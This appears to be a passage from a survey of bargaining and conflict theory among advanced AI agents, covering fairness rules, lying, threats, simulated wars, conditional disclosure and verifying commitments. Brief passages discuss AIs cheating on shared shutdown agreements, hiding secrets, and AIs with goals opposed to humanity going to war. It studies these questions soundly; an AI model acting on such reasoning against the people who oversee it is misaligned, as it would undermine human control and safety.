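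DiGiovanni challenged this claim in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Agents can share a decision theory, the ideal they consult, without sharing a decision procedure, the whole process that leads from their evidence to a choice. They may model the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts for calculations they can't do exactly. If Ann and Ben both endorse functional decision theory but differ in these ways, Ann can't assume that Ben's demand will match hers.

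Capable agents won't necessarily converge on the same bargaining procedure, because how well a procedure works depends on who is on the other side. An AI that has dealt mostly with soft bargainers may learn to ask for more than one that has dealt mostly with tough ones, and both may have learned correctly from their experience. An agent that is confident enough that the other will concede may also have a reason to make its choice independent of the other's. Updatelessness doesn't remove this incentive, because two agents who both refuse to adjust to each other's demands are still playing Chicken.

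A commenter on the essay objected that causal reasoners would benefit from committing to act like LDT agents, so the two kinds of agent would end up behaving alike. DiGiovanni replied that such a commitment helps when the other party can see it and respond, but may not help when both parties choose before observing anything about each other, which is when they would have to rely on shared reasoning.

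The best answer to DiGiovanni is that a moderate chance of facing a similar agent can be enough to discourage greedy demands, so agents don't all need to be alike. Suppose Ann assigns probability q to Ben deciding exactly as she does, and thinks his demand is otherwise independent of hers. If she demands $7 and Ben decides as she does, he also demands $7 and they get nothing. Even if he would otherwise always settle for $3, she expects only 7 × (1 − q) dollars, while demanding $5 would always get her $5. So when q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent, $5 is the better demand whatever she believes about Ben's demand when he decides independently. For $5 to be better than demanding nearly the whole $10, q has to be about one half.

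Agents who don't think alike may have other reasons to moderate their demands. The same commenter suggested that one agent might simulate the other and find that it refuses high demands, or might know that most agents accept only roughly fair ones. DiGiovanni agrees that a wider range of agents will accept fair demands, and expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. But by the same reasoning, an agent that commits to a high demand can expect the other to adapt to that demand.

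DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, later suggested that rational agents may fall into several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster can predict each other accurately by examining their own reasoning. Past behaviour may not reliably predict how agents in other clusters will act, since their earlier bargains may have involved lower stakes and they may have since changed their beliefs about others.

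If that is right, the probability q could be high within a cluster and close to zero between clusters. This may do little harm when Ann and Ben divide $10, because an even split is likely to stand out to agents in every cluster. It matters more when their options are lopsided. If Ann comes from a cluster that uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Ben from one that uses Nash's, their demands are incompatible, though each would have reached agreement with a member of their own cluster.

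## Refusing unfair offers and discounting threats, 2013–2024

Two agents with different ideas of a fair split can reach a deal if one gives way. But others will demand more from an agent if they can predict that it will give way, and an agent that never gives way loses every deal with anyone who honestly sees fairness differently. Since 2013 several writers have looked for a policy between these extremes, under which nobody can profit from a greedy demand, however early they commit to it.

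### Four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) started from a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players can read each other's source code, so they can reach binding agreements. They get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect.

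Suppose Ann reads Ben's code and finds that he will defect once and cooperate three times, provided she cooperates in all four rounds. She would get 9 and he would get 14. If she refuses, both defect throughout and she gets 8. Yudkowsky considered it obvious that she should refuse, because anyone who could see from her code that she accepts such bargains would never offer her a better one.

But Ben may sincerely believe that 11 for Ann and 13 for himself is fair. (The game limits him to about 12.7 when she gets 11, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Yudkowsky suggested that they could then settle for something like 10 for Ann and 11 for Ben, which gives both more than 8. Ben gets less than the 12 he could have had by accepting Ann's standard, so he gains nothing by holding to his own. Ann likewise gets less than the 11 that Ben's standard would have given her.

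As a general principle, a party should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain the party considers fair. The party can prepare a series of fallbacks, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. The other side loses a little with each step, so it has no reason to push for the next one. But the loss has to be real. A seller who offers half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter a customer who can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

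### Accepting with some probability

In the ultimatum game, Ben can only accept or refuse Ann's offer, so there are no intermediate bargains to fall back on. Yudkowsky later suggested that Ben could create them by accepting at random. Suppose Ben thinks $5 of the $10 is fair and Ann offers him x dollars, where x is less than 5. If he accepts with probability p, she expects p × (10 − x). She gains nothing from the low offer as long as this is less than $5, so Ben needs

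p < 5 / (10 − x).

For an offer of $4, the limit is 5/6, or about 83.3 percent. If Ben accepts 83 percent of the time, Ann expects $4.98 and he expects $3.32. For an offer of $1, the limit is 5/9, so he can still accept more than half the time. He can also accept lower offers at rates further below their limits, so that Ann's expected payoff keeps falling as she offers less.

If Ben instead refused everything below $5, he would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought $4.99 was fair.

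Proposers can protect themselves in the same way. If Ben insists on $9, Ann can offer him $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. He then expects $4.50, less than he would get by accepting an even split. Two LDT agents can avoid the standoff this way, but only if they add a standard of fairness to their decision theory.

The rule can also handle commitments in other games. In a game of Chicken, suppose a driver gets 5 by driving on while the other swerves, −1 by swerving alone, 0 if both swerve, and −100 in a crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 2 on average, which Ben considers fair. If Ann commits to driving on, Ben can swerve with 97 percent probability. Ann then expects 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, which is less than she would have expected from agreeing to the coin toss. Advocates of the rule also offer it as an answer to commitment races.

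When deterrence fails in this game, Ben's expected payoff is about −4, compared with −1 if he always swerved. Likewise, refusing 17 percent of $4 offers costs him 68 cents per offer on average. The policy is worthwhile only if enough people predict it and treat him better as a result. If Ann has already bound herself without learning anything about Ben, his refusals can't influence her, though they may still influence others. A refusal also has to be final, because if Ann could repeat her $4 offer after each one, Ben would soon accept and she would get her $6.

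Ben may also need to refuse more often because some other responders accept low offers more readily. Suppose he accepts $3 offers 70 percent of the time, which gives Ann $4.90 on average, but some responders accept them 90 percent of the time, which gives her $6.30. If Ann can't tell them apart and more than one responder in 14 accepts that often, she earns more on average by offering $3 than by offering $5.

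### How people respond to low offers

People in experiments refuse low offers too. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders refused 16 percent of offers. They refused less often when there was more money to divide.

De Neys and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, measured how often people accepted particular splits. The table scales these splits to $10 and compares the results with Yudkowsky's rule.

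| Offer | Acceptance limit under the rule | Measured acceptance | Proposer's average payoff, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 98% | $4.90 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 17% | $1.36 |
| $1 | 55.6% | 11% | $0.99 |

Of these four offers, an even split earns the proposer the most on average. But people refuse low offers far more often than is needed to make the even split the best choice. A proposer who offers $3 instead of $5 loses $1.75 on average, when a loss of a few cents would be enough to discourage the lower offer. The presence of soft responders might justify some of the extra refusals.

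Other evidence suggests that people respond to more than the amount of money. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports that responders refuse the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. That makes sense if refusals serve to deter, since refusing a low offer can't deter a proposer who had nothing better to give. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in a large set of classroom experiments accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones, so an even split may have a special status.

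It is less likely that people refuse unfair offers because they have reasoned that refusing is a good policy. De Neys and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers accepted more unfair offers. A review, *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, also links higher cognitive ability to accepting lower offers. People's refusals may deter unfair offers without anyone planning them for that purpose.

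### Why liars prosper

Yudkowsky's schemes waste part of the gains whenever the parties disagree about fairness. Stuart Armstrong's earlier *In the Pareto World Liars Prosper* suggests that some waste may be unavoidable. Suppose two parties report how much they value each option, and a fixed rule uses these reports to choose an agreement. If the rule always chooses an efficient agreement and treats symmetric reports symmetrically, one party can gain by lying in some situations.

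Armstrong's proof compares two bargaining problems. In both, the parties can choose any of the listed outcomes or a lottery between them. With Ann's payoff first, the outcomes are:

- Problem 1: (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55).
- Problem 2: (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4).

If both parties are honest, symmetry and efficiency require (0.95, 0.95) in problem 1 and (0.55, 0.55) in problem 2.

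Suppose that in problem 1 Ben claims (0.95, 0.95) is worth only 0.4 to him. In problem 2, Ann claims that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to her and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95. The reports in the two problems are now identical, so the rule must choose the same point in both. To look efficient under these reports, that point must lie either between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.4) or between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0).

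Whichever point the rule chooses, one of the players gains by lying. If the point is between the first two, Ben gains by lying in problem 1, because his true payoff is between 0.95 and 1. If it is between the last two, or at (0.95, 0.4), Ann gains by lying in problem 2, because her true payoff is at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

An inefficient rule can avoid this. If the parties toss a coin and the winner chooses the outcome, neither has a reason to lie. But in problem 1 they would expect only 0.5 each, when they could have had 0.95.

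Armstrong (2013) showed in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a liar who knows an honest party's preferences can obtain any single outcome that both prefer to disagreement. For example, Ann could claim that she likes only the split that gives her $9.99 and Ben one cent, and that she would much rather have no deal than any other split. If both parties lie like this, they usually reach no deal. In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extended the result to bargaining solutions in general and suggested that only variants of the coin toss are proof against lying.

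Full information does not remove the problem, although Armstrong lists inspecting the other party's code among the remedies. Ben can know exactly what Ann wants and still disagree with her about what is fair. Ann could sincerely adopt a standard that favors her, or build a successor that holds it. A procedure for agents with different standards therefore has to ensure that they do not gain by adopting self-serving ones, even if nobody can lie.

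### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful scheme. Each party names the efficient split it considers fair and receives the amount the other party's split gives it. If Ann names $6 for herself and $4 for Ben, while Ben names $5 each, Ann gets $5 and Ben gets $4, so only $1 is wasted. Ann can't gain by exaggerating what she deserves, because her choice affects only Ben's payoff.

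But she can't lose by exaggerating either. She could name $10 for herself and nothing for Ben and still get her $5. Another commenter called agents "pirates" if they put their own payoff first but, when it makes no difference to them, prefer others to get less. A pirate would leave Ben with nothing. Armstrong acknowledged that parties could also use this power for blackmail.

Yudkowsky's descending steps solve this by adding a small penalty. Suppose that for every dollar Ann falls short of her $6, she takes 10 cents off the $4 she would allow Ben. Ben applies the same penalty when he falls short of his $5. If Ann gets a dollars and Ben gets b, then

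b = 4 − 0.1 × (6 − a) and a = 5 − 0.1 × (5 − b).

Solving these gives Ann about $4.89 and Ben about $3.89. Ann would have done better to accept Ben's standard and take $5. If she had asked for $7 instead of $6, she would have received only $4.78. A smaller penalty would bring the result closer to Armstrong's, but it would give Ann less reason to moderate her demand.

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) developed a formal version for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, though it may be exploiting others. Whatever the others do, a player must have some response that keeps the outcome in its fair set. Technical conditions also apply, including one that rules out certain sudden jumps in the acceptable responses as the others change their behavior. Under these conditions, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the fair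 sets have at least one outcome in common. The players then choose an outcome that is efficient among those the sets share.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each if both always cooperated. Each thinks it should have to cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it reduces the other's 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. Both end up with about 0.77, which is 23 percent less than they would get by always cooperating.

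In another example, one player always cooperates and regards any resulting outcome as fair. Every outcome in the overlap is then efficient compared with the rest, so the procedure doesn't determine how much the other player cooperates.

These schemes prevent some disagreements from ending in total loss, but agents with different ideas of fairness still end up below the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient outcomes. If Ann offers $4 because she believes it is fair and Ben accepts 83 percent of the time, they lose $1.70 on average. In the lopsided problem where Ann insisted on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Ben on Nash's, Armstrong's scheme would give Ann 6 and Ben 4.29 instead of nothing, but Ann could have had 7.14 without reducing Ben's payoff.

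The schemes also leave open what is fair. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of fairness, since the units of each party's payoffs are arbitrary. For parties who could fight, one candidate for a fair split gives each a share equal to its chance of winning. But as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, if both parties would lose enough by fighting, each can argue that both would be better off letting it take everything than fighting.

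### Paying whoever can do most harm

Threats make it harder to choose a fair split. Under both Nash's formula and the coco value, Ann's power to attack Ben raised her share of the $10 from $5 to $7. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, describes how this gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting others, even if nobody ever uses them. For example, if Ann acquires an option that she doesn't care about but that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 from him.

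Diffractor traced the problem to one of the coco value's axioms, that having more options never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken above, suppose Ann's car was built without a steering wheel. Any sensible opponent will swerve, which gives her 5. If she could steer, Ben could reasonably ask her to take turns swerving, which would give her 2 on average, so an extra option can make her worse off. If the drivers can pay each other, the coco value gives Ann 2 in both cases, because it rewards Ben for being able to crash into a car that can't turn.

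Diffractor first considered requiring each party's fallback if talks fail to be its best response to the other's, so that neither could choose one just to hurt the other. Ann's attack costs her a dollar, so she would drop it and the split would return to $5 each. But many games have several such pairs of fallbacks, and the parties may prefer different ones. A commenter also objected that agents following updateless or functional decision theory would still threaten the attack if that made Ben pay.

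### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a replacement for the coco value called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". The two-player version assumes that the players can pay each other. Suppose Ann moves first. She chooses an action and pays Ben just enough to choose the reply that gives them the largest joint total, instead of the reply he likes best. The most that she can keep is

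A = the maximum, over her actions, of (the largest joint total − Ben's largest payoff),

where both amounts in brackets are the largest that Ben's replies make possible. Let B be the corresponding amount for Ben if he moves first, and let s be the largest joint total in the whole game. Whoever moves second gets the rest of s. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders:

½s + ½(A − B) for Ann, and ½s − ½(A − B) for Ben.

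Nash's formula has the same form as ROSE's, but it uses the advantage a player can force by hurting the other, while ROSE uses the surplus each player can extract by moving first. If Ann can destroy some of Ben's payoff whatever he does, using that power reduces both amounts in the brackets equally, so A doesn't rise. In the $10 example, whoever moves first can claim everything, so A and B are both 10, and Ann and Ben get $5 each whether or not she can attack.

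Suppose Ben likes to play loud music at night. The music is worth $4 to him but costs Ann $6 in lost sleep, and all she can do is pay him to stop. Their joint total is highest when he keeps quiet, at zero. Ann would have to pay him $4, so A is −4, while B is 4. The ROSE value is therefore −$4 for Ann and $4 for Ben, so she pays him what the music is worth to him, compared with $5 under the coco value.

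Now suppose Ben buys a siren that he doesn't want to hear but that would cost Ann $100 if it sounded. Under the coco value, Ann's payment rises to $50, but under ROSE she still pays $4.

For cases like this, in which one party can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that ROSE is the only solution that meets five conditions. The result must be efficient, and neither party may get less than it can guarantee itself. Adding an option that duplicates existing ones must change nothing, and the party who acts must never lose by having more options. Adding a free way to destroy payoffs must also have no effect.

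The proof starts with an imaginary version of the game in which Ben can keep quiet or press a button that gives him $4 and leaves Ann at −$4. Each can guarantee themselves that much, and their payoffs can't add up to more than zero, so this must be the result. Next, Ben gains the power to destroy his own or Ann's payoff for free, which by assumption doesn't change the result. He can now reproduce the effect of playing music by pressing the button and destroying $2 of Ann's payoff, so adding the option to play music doesn't change the result either.

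In the final case, there is no button and no power to destroy. Ben has fewer options than before, so he can't get more than $4, but he can guarantee himself $4 by playing music. He therefore gets $4, and because the outcome is efficient, Ann gets −$4.

Diffractor did not have an equally convincing proof for games where both players can act. With more than two players, the ROSE value averages over every order in which they could move.

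When the parties can't pay each other, a bargaining problem can have more than one ROSE solution. Diffractor tentatively suggests bargaining again over which to use. The lopsided problem has only one, halfway between Ann's favorite agreement, (10, 0), and the efficient agreement that Ben likes best, (6, 6). It gives Ann 8 and Ben 3. Since the Nash solution gives them 6 each, adding ROSE to the list of reasonable standards widens the possible disagreement.

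ROSE gives up the coco value's guarantee that extra options never hurt. In Chicken, it gives Ann 5 if she can't steer and 2 if she can. That seems right if her car was built without a steering wheel, but she could also throw the wheel away before the race. If Ben then applied ROSE to the game that remained, he would reward the kind of commitment Schelling described. To avoid this, he has to apply it to the game as it was before she acted, so they need to agree on when the game began.

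Diffractor also acknowledged that ROSE is vulnerable to conditional threats, which make only some of the other party's choices worse. Suppose Ann can rig Ben's speakers, at no cost to herself, so that playing music would leave him at −$10 but keeping quiet would not harm him. If she moves first, he keeps quiet without being paid, so A rises from −4 to 0. B is still 4, so her payment falls from $4 to $2. The threat saves her $2 whether the damage would be $10 or $1,000, so under ROSE, making a conditional threat more destructive than necessary brings no further gain.

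### Threats and ordinary bargaining

Ann's rigging of Ben's speakers could be extortion or a way to protect her sleep, depending on whether he was entitled to play the music. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal raised the same problem using the example of a homeowner who can defend his gold against a thief. The defense is a conditional threat, since it harms the thief only if he tries to steal. A thief who ignored all threats would go ahead with the robbery, so complete resistance to threats isn't obviously desirable.

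Another commenter described a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Under ROSE, the customer needs to pay only a cent, because the baker gains nothing by throwing the loaf away and his refusal therefore counts only as a threat. But if the two must agree on a price before any sale can happen, ROSE divides the gain equally, so an item worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer would sell for $9. The same sale can therefore have very different results depending on how someone models it.

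A policy of never giving in to threats has a similar problem when both parties adopt it. Diffractor imagines a driver in Chicken who insists on driving straight. When the other driver warns that he will crash rather than accept such unfair treatment, the first treats the warning as a threat and ignores it. If both drivers think this way, they crash.

Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule depends less on identifying threats, because Ben can treat a $4 offer the same way whether Ann is greedy, honestly mistaken or bound by an earlier commitment. He can even apply the rule to a machine that someone built to make low offers, since accepting them would encourage people to build more such machines. But he shouldn't refuse to harvest a field just because its yield is unfairly small. Nobody chose the yield in the hope that he would accept it, so refusing can't get him a better one.

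Ben still needs a standard of fairness to know which offers to refuse, and his refusals can look like threats. One commenter on the 2013 post called Yudkowsky's penalties "pure blackmail". If Ann believes that $6 for her and $4 for Ben is fair, she will see him as threatening to destroy the whole $10 unless she gives him another dollar. If her policy is to ignore threats, she will keep offering him $4.

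## Whether fully informed superintelligences would ever fight, 2017–2026

Ann and Ben can disagree about what is fair and still agree about who would win a fight. In a 2017 discussion of very capable AIs on the forum LessWrong, one contributor claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents would fight because neither could trust the source code it got from the other. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes there as cousin_it, replied that war wastes resources and happens only when the two sides expect different outcomes, so at least one of them must be wrong. He argued that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they would agree on its likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion.

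He suggested several ways to do this. Two AIs could fight over 1 percent of the universe, or simulate the whole war, and bind themselves beforehand to accept the result. If one had a secret advantage, the other could promise it a larger share if the advantage turned out to be real. To make the promise believable, the AI making it could let the other watch it build a successor that visibly contained the promise. They could also build a joint AI in a place they both monitored, gradually hand over all their resources to it, and shut themselves down. The joint AI would pursue a weighted sum of their goals, with the weights set by bargaining. *Values handshakes* describes a similar merger, in which the new superintelligence holds the values of both parents in proportion to their strength.

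One commenter answered that political scientists had already found two reasons why rational opponents might fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, traced such wars mainly to hidden information that each side has a motive to misstate, and to promises that neither side can trust the other to keep. Slepnev partly dealt with the second problem by including the ability to make binding promises in his definition of "sufficiently rational".

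### What a war forecast leaves open

Fearon's model gives the bargaining range for any odds and costs. Suppose Ann would win a fight over the $10 with probability p, and that fighting would cost her c₁ dollars and Ben c₂ dollars. She expects 10p − c₁ from fighting and he expects 10(1 − p) − c₂. If they settle peacefully and Ann gets x dollars, both do better than by fighting whenever

10p − c₁ < x < 10p + c₂.

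With even odds and costs of $2 each, this range runs from $3 to $7, as in the earlier example. If Ann would win four times out of five, it runs from $6 to $10. Both ranges are $4 wide because the width equals the total cost of the war, whatever the odds.

Ann and Ben may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon accepted that this could cause a war but doubted that it often did, since the parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. A lottery with the same odds as the war would be worth $2 more to each of them than fighting. Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible.

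The calculation also assumes that whoever decides to fight suffers the losses. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. The commenter who cited him pointed out that a superintelligence might not be a single agent either, so one part of it could start a war that benefits that part and harms the rest.

Both parties would rather accept any division in the range than fight. Slepnev's rule, which gives Ann 10p dollars, always falls inside it. Suppose the odds are even, but a fight would cost Ann 50 cents and Ben $3.50. Ann's share could then be anywhere from $4.50 to $8.50, and the same forecast of the war leads to different divisions under different bargaining rules. Slepnev's rule gives Ann $5. Nash's solution gives her $6.50, because it also takes account of how much more Ben would lose by fighting. If Ann can make a single final demand, as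 in Fearon's main model, she gets almost $8.50.

Slepnev called bargaining between the AIs a very hard problem about which "we know almost nothing", but he expected destructive power to count. If an AI that cared only about making paperclips could destroy half of what its rival valued, he thought a merged AI would give paperclips more weight. Another contributor objected that this would encourage the paperclip maker to acquire weapons before the talks, which could start an arms race. Slepnev replied that the parties would foresee the race and its cost, and bargain as if it had already happened. That would avoid the waste, but they would have to agree on how both a hypothetical arms race and a hypothetical war would end.

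### Hidden strength

Two rational sides can expect different outcomes because each may know things the other doesn't. If Ann and Ben each put their own chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects $5 from fighting, and only an even split leaves both at least as well off as war would. If each is certain of winning, each expects $8, and no division of $10 will satisfy both.

Fearon didn't think hidden information alone could explain a war, because both sides would gain by sharing it. He had to explain why they don't. Suppose Ben is either strong, with an even chance of winning, or weak, with a one-in-five chance. At $2 each for fighting, a strong Ben expects $3 from it and a weak Ben expects nothing. Ann can make one final demand. If she asks for $7, Ben will accept whether he is strong or weak. If she asks for almost the whole $10, a weak Ben will accept but a strong Ben will fight, which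 is worth $3 to her. When she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he is weak, the greedy demand is worth about

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 dollars,

so she makes it, and they fight one time in five.

A strong Ben can't prevent the fight just by telling Ann he is strong, because a weak Ben would say the same to get $3. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders paid little attention to the warning because they knew Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it would fight.

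Proof is more convincing than words, but giving it can do more harm to the side that gives it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies. But to persuade the Russians, they would have had to explain how they planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

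An advantage of Slepnev's simulated war is that the parties don't need to agree on the odds. If Ann and Ben are each certain of winning, each expects to get $8 from a real war and $10 from a binding simulation. Later researchers developed simulated conflict as a way to limit the damage when parties make incompatible demands.

But the simulation is only as accurate as the information the parties put into it, including their secret weapons and plans. Whoever loses the simulation has learned the winner's secrets and may have a better chance in a real war, so both must be bound to the result before they reveal anything. Slepnev's critics also argued that if the parties have enough to hide that they sometimes fight instead of bargaining, they might also sometimes fight instead of agreeing to exchange information. Even disclosing that one has a secret advantage reveals something, and the advantage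 might itself be a way to cheat on commitments.

Parties who have shared everything they know could still disagree if they started from different assumptions. Slepnev proposed treating such disagreements as differences in values. An AI that thinks a coin has a 90 percent chance of landing heads makes the same choices as one that thinks the chance is 50 percent but cares nine times as much about what happens after heads. This may help the AIs design a joint successor, but it doesn't make them agree on the odds of a war. If both are too optimistic, they still need something like the simulation, because no fixed division will satisfy both.

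### Revealing secrets on conditions

When a party can prove what it knows, hidden information often comes out without any special arrangement. The strongest kind of opponent reveals its strength to get a better offer. Anyone who stays silent then looks weaker, so the next strongest kind reveals its strength too, and so on. Economists call this unraveling.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which unraveling fails. In terms of Ann and Ben, suppose Ben can prove that his army is strong only by admitting Ann's inspectors, who would also discover which of two sites is his weak point. Ann doesn't dare make a sneak attack now, because she would lose more by hitting the wrong site than she would gain by hitting the right one. Once she knew the site, she would attack it even if they had agreed not to go to war. So if a strong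 Ben admits the inspectors, Ann leaves him $3, which is no more than he expects from fighting, and he also suffers the sneak attack. He therefore keeps them out, and Ann, who still thinks he is probably weak, makes the demand that leads to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a commitment device, which responds to the other players' devices much as programs do in program games. The device determines the player's action and which other players see the player's private information. Ben's device could admit the inspectors only if Ann's device will leave his weak point alone and let him keep $5 if he is strong. If Ann submits any other device, Ben's reveals nothing and punishes her. If Ben is strong and he and Ann use matching devices, each gets $5 instead of the $3 they would expect from fighting.

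The general result is another folk theorem. Equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player, whatever that player privately knows, at least what the player could expect if the others punished them without revealing their own information. Efficient outcomes are possible if they meet this condition.

An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered players who could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information. Because players could lie, an outcome could be an equilibrium only if nobody would gain from lying. That requirement can make full efficiency impossible, for example in sales where neither the buyer nor the seller knows what the item is worth to the other. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement, because the other players can see the truth before they act.

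DiGiovanni and Clifton also extended Oesterheld's 2018 program, which sometimes cooperates unconditionally, to cover conditional disclosure. A cheat can exploit this, but if the program cooperates unconditionally with a probability of 1 percent, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

Conditional disclosure doesn't help with information that a party has but can't prove. If Ben could bear a long war better than Ann thinks but can't prove it, she still has the same reason to make a greedy demand. The theorem also assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is. If they don't, revealing everything might still leave them with different estimates of who would win.

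Reading the other side's code is also a problem because the code may contain secrets that its owner wants to reveal only under certain conditions. One of Slepnev's critics had made the same objection to building a successor while the other side watches. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AIs in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code, but they can report only what the commitment devices decide. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

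After complete disclosure, the parties still have to choose a split. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, the parties must aim for the same one or be flexible about which they accept.

### Promises that rational parties can't keep

Ann and Ben may also fight when they know everything about each other but can't make binding commitments. Suppose they are dividing $10, a war costs each of them $2, and whoever attacks first has an 80 percent chance of winning the full $10. Each then expects $6 from a surprise attack, so a peaceful division would have to give each of them at least $6, which is more than $10 allows. They would both prefer $5 each to attacking at the same moment, which is worth only $3 each at even odds, but neither can trust the other not to strike.

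A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose there is $10 to divide this year and another $10 next year, and that a war this year would settle both. Ann's chance of winning is 30 percent now and will be 80 percent next year. By then Ben would expect nothing from fighting, so Ann could demand the whole $10. The most she can offer him for peace is therefore this year's $10. If he attacks now, he expects

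0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 dollars,

so he attacks. A binding promise of $7 a year would have given him $14 and left Ann with $6, which is $2 more than she expects from the war. As Fearon stresses, the weakening side in such a case isn't afraid of being attacked later. It is afraid of the peace it will have to accept.

Sometimes the deal itself would shift the balance of power. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights in 1967, which would have strengthened whoever held them in later disputes. Slepnev's merger has a similar weakness, because each transfer of resources to the joint AI changes what the original AIs could do to each other. He thought the AIs could arrange the transfers so that breaking the agreement would help the other side. The contributor he was debating pointed to the last step, when both are supposed to shut down and either could gain by staying on. Slepnev trusted that superintelligences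 would find a secure procedure, but he didn't describe one.

### Checking what an AI has bound itself to

Binding promises would solve all of these problems, so much depends on whether AIs could make them and others could check them. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä surveyed the ways AIs might do so and found a serious drawback in each.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
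|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | AIs inspect each other's code or inner workings | Neural networks may be too opaque |
| Arbitrator | A far more powerful system judges whether each AI means what it promises | Running it may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Network of trust | Two AIs that can't judge each other rely on a third that both trust | Trust depends on accidents of design and history |
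| Automatic device | A simple machine carries out the commitment | It can't handle complex deals and may misfire |
| Delegation | An AI sends an agent whose own goals favor keeping the commitment | The agent may be as hard to read as the AI that sent it |
| Reputation | An AI keeps its word so that others will deal with it later | It may break its word once the stakes are high enough |

AI systems with transparent designs would come closest to what the theory of program games assumes. Early writers on AI safety often imagined advanced systems with compact designs and clearly written goals that another AI could read. But developers now train large neural networks whose behavior depends on vast numbers of learned parameters and is not written down in any single part of the network. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless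 their developers had worked together to make this possible.

Greater intelligence may not be enough to overcome this. Leskelä notes that nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that even the 302 neurons of a well-studied worm are still mostly not understood. An arbitrator might therefore have to rely partly on an AI's history and on small inconsistencies in its behavior. But a superhuman AI might be able to redesign itself so that others could understand it, and it would have a reason to do so if it expected better deals. Leskelä suggests that commitments could be weak among the first superhuman systems and become much stronger among their successors.

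Even perfectly readable code might not be enough. Ben would need to know that the program Ann shows him is the one that will act, that she has no other copies elsewhere, and that she didn't start another plan before letting him inspect her. More intelligence would help him look for such tricks and help her hide them, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Leskelä also argues that cooperative promises may be easier to verify than threats. If Ann wants to promise Ben a fair share, he has good reason to help her prove she means it. If she wants to threaten him, he may refuse to take part in a demanding process that would only make the threat effective. This supports the prediction of peace and makes the split less likely to depend on threats the way it does in Nash's formula. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they can show that an attack will follow a refusal but can't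 encode the terms of a complicated trade. Ben also takes a risk if he refuses to check, since Ann may have committed to the threat anyway.

### When one side is human

Some of these obstacles might disappear between two superintelligences with similar designs. Conflict between AIs and humans is a harder case. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs whose goals conflict with ours and who have roughly as much power as we do. He argues that hidden information and unreliable promises would both be especially serious problems.

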